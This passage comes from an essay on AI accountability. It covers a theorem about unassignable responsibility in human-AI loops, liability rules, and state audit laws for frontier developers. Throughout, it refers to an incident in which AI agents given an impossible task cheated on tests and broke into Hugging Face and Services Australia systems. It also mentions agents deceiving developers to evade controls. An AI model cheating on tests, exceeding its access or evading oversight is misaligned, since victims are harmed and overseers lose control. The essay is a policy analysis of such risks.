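From these, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that nobody in the loop can foresee particular outcomes with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy. If the smallest mixed cycle has n members, their shares can total at most n times that amount. This total is below 1 when compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, so the four requirements conflict above that threshold.

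Suppose a loan officer and three AI agents form such a loop. Then n is 4 and the threshold is 0.75.

| Executive autonomy | Epistemic autonomy | Compound autonomy | Largest share for each member | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.9375 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

In the last row, 24 percent of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an audit wouldn't help, since it doesn't change what the members could have foreseen. Making the agents more transparent to the loan officer would help, but by Tibebu and Shemtaga's definitions that makes the agents less autonomous.

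n counts only the members of the smallest mixed cycle, so the 1,200 agents at OpenAI don't raise the threshold to 0.999. The theorem may not cover the attack at all, because for days nobody at OpenAI was responding to what the agents did. It applies only to systems with a mixed cycle, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that systems without one remain governable at any level of autonomy. Taken literally, this means a company could make accountability possible again by removing the human from the loop, which is hard to believe.

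The limit on foresight is the weakest step in the proof. Someone who can't predict what any particular agent will do may still predict the kind of thing that will happen, just as an insurer can expect a number of crashes without knowing who will crash. One of the preprint's derivations adds the outcome's ordinary probability to the limit, but the final formula omits it. For a common type of outcome, the members of a loop could therefore foresee much more than the theorem allows. OpenAI knew from long experience that models cheat on tests. It could have foreseen that agents with an impossible task would try to cheat, even if it couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim.

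The theorem is also less reassuring below the threshold than it looks, because software can hold shares of responsibility. When compound autonomy is 0.70, the loan officer can bear at most 0.30, and the other 0.70 has to go to three programs that can't pay compensation or be sorry. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated collectives, but they acknowledge that this only checks whether the model is internally consistent.

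### What the law doesn't need to trace

Much of the law can assign responsibility without meeting these four requirements. Under joint and several liability, each defendant may owe the victim full compensation for a harm that several of them caused together, so the victim doesn't need shares of responsibility that add up to 1. Strict liability can make a company pay for harm it took reasonable care to prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act establishes which entity must answer for a car's driving before the car goes into use. A legislature could similarly make whoever operates an agent answerable for any system the agent breaks into.

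Tibebu and Shemtaga are aware of this, and cite joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they think highly autonomous groups will need. They would say that a rule like the one for agents gives up the link between responsibility and foresight. That would be a serious loss for punishment, because it is unfair to convict a researcher of something she had little chance of foreseeing. It is much easier to accept for compensation, as the law already does when it makes an employer pay for an employee's carelessness.

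The theorem is therefore most relevant to attempts to divide blame among individuals. An inquiry might try to divide blame for the Hugging Face attack among the team that saw the signs in May, the leaders who missed them in July, and whoever approved the restart. It might well be left with some blame that it can't fairly assign to anyone. Hugging Face wouldn't have to wait for the result, because it could bring a claim against OpenAI without identifying a single employee or agent.

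The harder cases will involve agents from several companies. A law could let the victim recover full damages from any one company and leave the companies to divide the liability among themselves afterwards. But the victim has to know that there was a breach and whose agents were involved. Services Australia knew neither until it found OpenAI's email, so for 84 days it couldn't have used even the strictest liability rule.

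## Audit laws for AI developers

Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, after it was over. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The law is meant to make companies account for their safety precautions while they can still improve them.

NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 into law on 6 July. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the House passed it 110–0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

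### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A bank that merely uses such a model to assess loans has no duties under the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

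The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

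Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the precautions required when a model reaches them, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and precautions.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. The audit report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also cover whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework. This requirement is a little like the UK's Senior Managers Regime, but without personal fines.

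A developer can pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework, and may fail it by falling short of an ambitious one. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, it's much easier to prove that a company broke a written promise than that its model is unsafe, and a company that publicly weakens a promise can expect criticism.

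### How an audit differs from oversight

Human overseers watch what an AI system does and can stop it, while auditors examine the organisation responsible for the system, including whether that organisation has overseers and whether they can do their job.

OpenAI has a rule that staff must pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out a false alarm. An auditor checking a developer's compliance with a rule like this could confirm that it exists and that staff have read it, but would learn more by sampling past alerts and checking how staff responded to each. If staff wrongly ignored 20 of 400 alerts in a year, a random sample of 20 alerts would have a 35 percent chance of including none of those failures, while a sample of 60 would have about a 4 percent chance. An even better test would be to trigger a realistic alert without warning on a Saturday night and time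 the response.

This last test would produce the evidence about human oversight that Green wants from public agencies and that Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't require from deployers. The Illinois Act doesn't clearly require it either. It gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing systems.

### Who sees the audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

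TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Even if they could, that doesn't resolve the objection, because two competent auditors could still disagree about what "substantially complied" means.

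Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

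Accountability is therefore split, as it was after the Tempe crash. The auditor hears the fullest account but can't penalise anyone, while the attorney general can seek a penalty but may know less. The Act doesn't give injured people a right to sue over violations, though it leaves their existing rights intact. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 percent of that revenue. At the EU AI Act's rate of 3 percent, the maximum would be $600 million.

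### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same large developers, also requires them to publish and follow a framework, and sets the same maximum penalties. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but the final version appears to have dropped it. NPR Illinois reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law, and Akerman finds no clear mechanism in New York for verifying compliance.

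New York relies more on a public regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will receive developers' risk assessments every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department can also make and enforce rules. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A state could combine New York's specialist review of what developers submit with Illinois's approach of sending someone into the company to check whether it's true.

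Both states give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but Illinois defines the term narrowly. The summer's breaches by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so Illinois would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have had to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The report would have gone to the state rather than to Hugging Face or Services Australia.

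Two California bills from 2025 approach auditing differently. Senate Bill 813, as first proposed, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

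### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable.

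Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written an essay calling for AI companies to embed evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see decisions as the company makes them. If an evaluator had been at OpenAI in early July, they might have connected the warning signs from May with the plan to restart the tests. But the company would be granting access voluntarily and could withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

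| Scheme | Actor | Forum | Information | Judgment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Auditor, then attorney general | Framework, company materials, redacted audit report | Auditor on compliance, court on violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Framework, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | Regulator's review | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
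| California SB 813, as first proposed | Developers that seek certification | Private certifier designated by the attorney general | Evidence that the model meets the certifier's standards | Certified or not | Gain or loss of a legal defence |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | AI auditors | State agency | Enrolment details, reports of misconduct | Agency's review | Mainly loss of reputation or enrolment |
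| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Company board and external auditor | Whatever the company gives them | Auditor's opinion | None in law |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators whom each company admits | Continuing access on agreed terms | Evaluators' opinion | None guaranteed |

Illinois's law could make some of these promises binding. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Anthropic included its pledge to admit evaluators in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether it had done so, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if it hadn't. But the risk of a penalty also gives the company a reason to leave the pledge out.

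### Could Congress override the audit?

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrode these state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that treats some of them as pre-empted, or displaced by federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

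Congress does have the power, and in some respects a federal audit could be stricter than the Illinois one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal from June that would require developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, the proposal would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

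A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. That could displace the Illinois audit before it begins. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems.

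It may be hard to tell which law is stricter. A federal audit every six months would be more frequent than the Illinois audit, but the public would learn less from it if the results stayed confidential. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known critique of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other institutions. An auditor usually can't observe directly whether a hospital treats patients well, but can more easily check whether it has a system for monitoring treatment. Auditors therefore come to check the monitoring systems instead, which Power calls "the control of control".

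Some organisations adapt to audits by setting up a compliance department that produces the records an auditor needs, while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff put more effort into whatever leaves a record, so the audit changes the work itself. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

An AI developer has the same incentives when it writes its framework. An auditor can easily check the promise "The safety committee will review every model before release" because the committee keeps minutes. "Our monitors will detect an agent that tries to escape" is a much more important promise but harder to check. A company that expects an annual audit therefore has a reason to promise many reviews and few results. TSB's identical statements of readiness show how a company can collect more reviews without anyone examining the problem.

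Checking controls can still be useful, despite Power's critique. It seems to work best when a company has neglected something obvious, and worst when it has plenty of controls that don't work. An auditor who checked only the controls could have discovered in a day or two that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and rarely looked at the videos of its safety drivers. TSB, by contrast, had several layers of review, and its migration still failed.

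### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which used partnerships to keep debts off its books. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. A harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year after its staff destroyed documents about the audit.

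Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Firms that audit listed companies must now register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can discipline them. They can't sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. Independent directors, rather than the executives whose accounts are being audited, hire the auditor.

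The audited company still pays its auditor, however, and inspections still find problems. The Board's staff estimated that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had at least one deficiency so serious that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The rate across all audits may be lower, because inspectors choose many audits because they consider them risky. The reform also expanded the kind of auditing that worries Power, by requiring many auditors to report on a company's internal controls as well as its accounts.

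Illinois has adopted only part of this model. It bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result, but it has no register of auditors, no inspections and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

### Making auditors more reliable

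Registration would address several of these gaps. Under AB 1405, a state could at least identify the auditors and receive complaints about them. The federal proposal to license auditors could go further, because losing a licence would hurt an auditor more than losing one client.

Audits may be more accurate if AI developers don't choose or pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of change on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Normally, each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit,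 and the plants reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, although the experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most. It also relied on chimney measurements that a second team could repeat, and a judgment that a company's safety culture is adequate is harder to recheck. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its Act, so it could probably pay auditors from a similar fund.

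Auditors need **access** to check more than a developer's paperwork. Illinois lets a developer restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits are reasonable for secrets that a rival or a foreign government might steal, but they become a problem if the auditor can't keep enough evidence to defend a critical finding. The auditor should at least be able to require the developer to preserve what the auditor saw.

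Liability would give auditors another reason to be careful, but American courts have long been wary of imposing it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for mere negligence to everyone who might rely on their work, because the claims could be limitless. A small firm that audits an AI developer would also be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Under SB 813, certification would protect the developer from lawsuits, so developers would prefer a lenient certifier. Victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes unless the attorney general noticed and withdrew its designation.

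Publishing audit reports lets outsiders check the auditor. The Illinois report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their methods and conflicts of interest. If one audit firm finds no deviations at five developers while other firms keep finding them, journalists and legislators can ask why. This works only if companies don't redact the findings needed for such comparisons.

### Between one audit and the next

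Even an excellent annual audit can't stop a system that does harm within minutes. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's controls in March could not have known in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The audit may also be out of date. Illinois requires one audit a year rather than one per model, so a developer could release several models between audits. If a serious weakness appears the day after an audit ends, the next auditor may not examine it for almost a year, and the developer then has 30 days to publish the findings. Illinois also requires developers to provide for quarterly summaries and anonymous reports from employees. These could reveal the problem sooner, but they also take weeks or months.

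Embedded evaluators would notice more than periodic auditors because they would be there when the company changed a model or restarted a test. But they couldn't read AI agents' messages fast enough to stop them either. Stopping such agents requires automatic monitors, limits on what they can access, and staff who can pause them without waiting for permission. An auditor can test all of these safeguards, but the company still needs someone on duty between audits, including on weekends.
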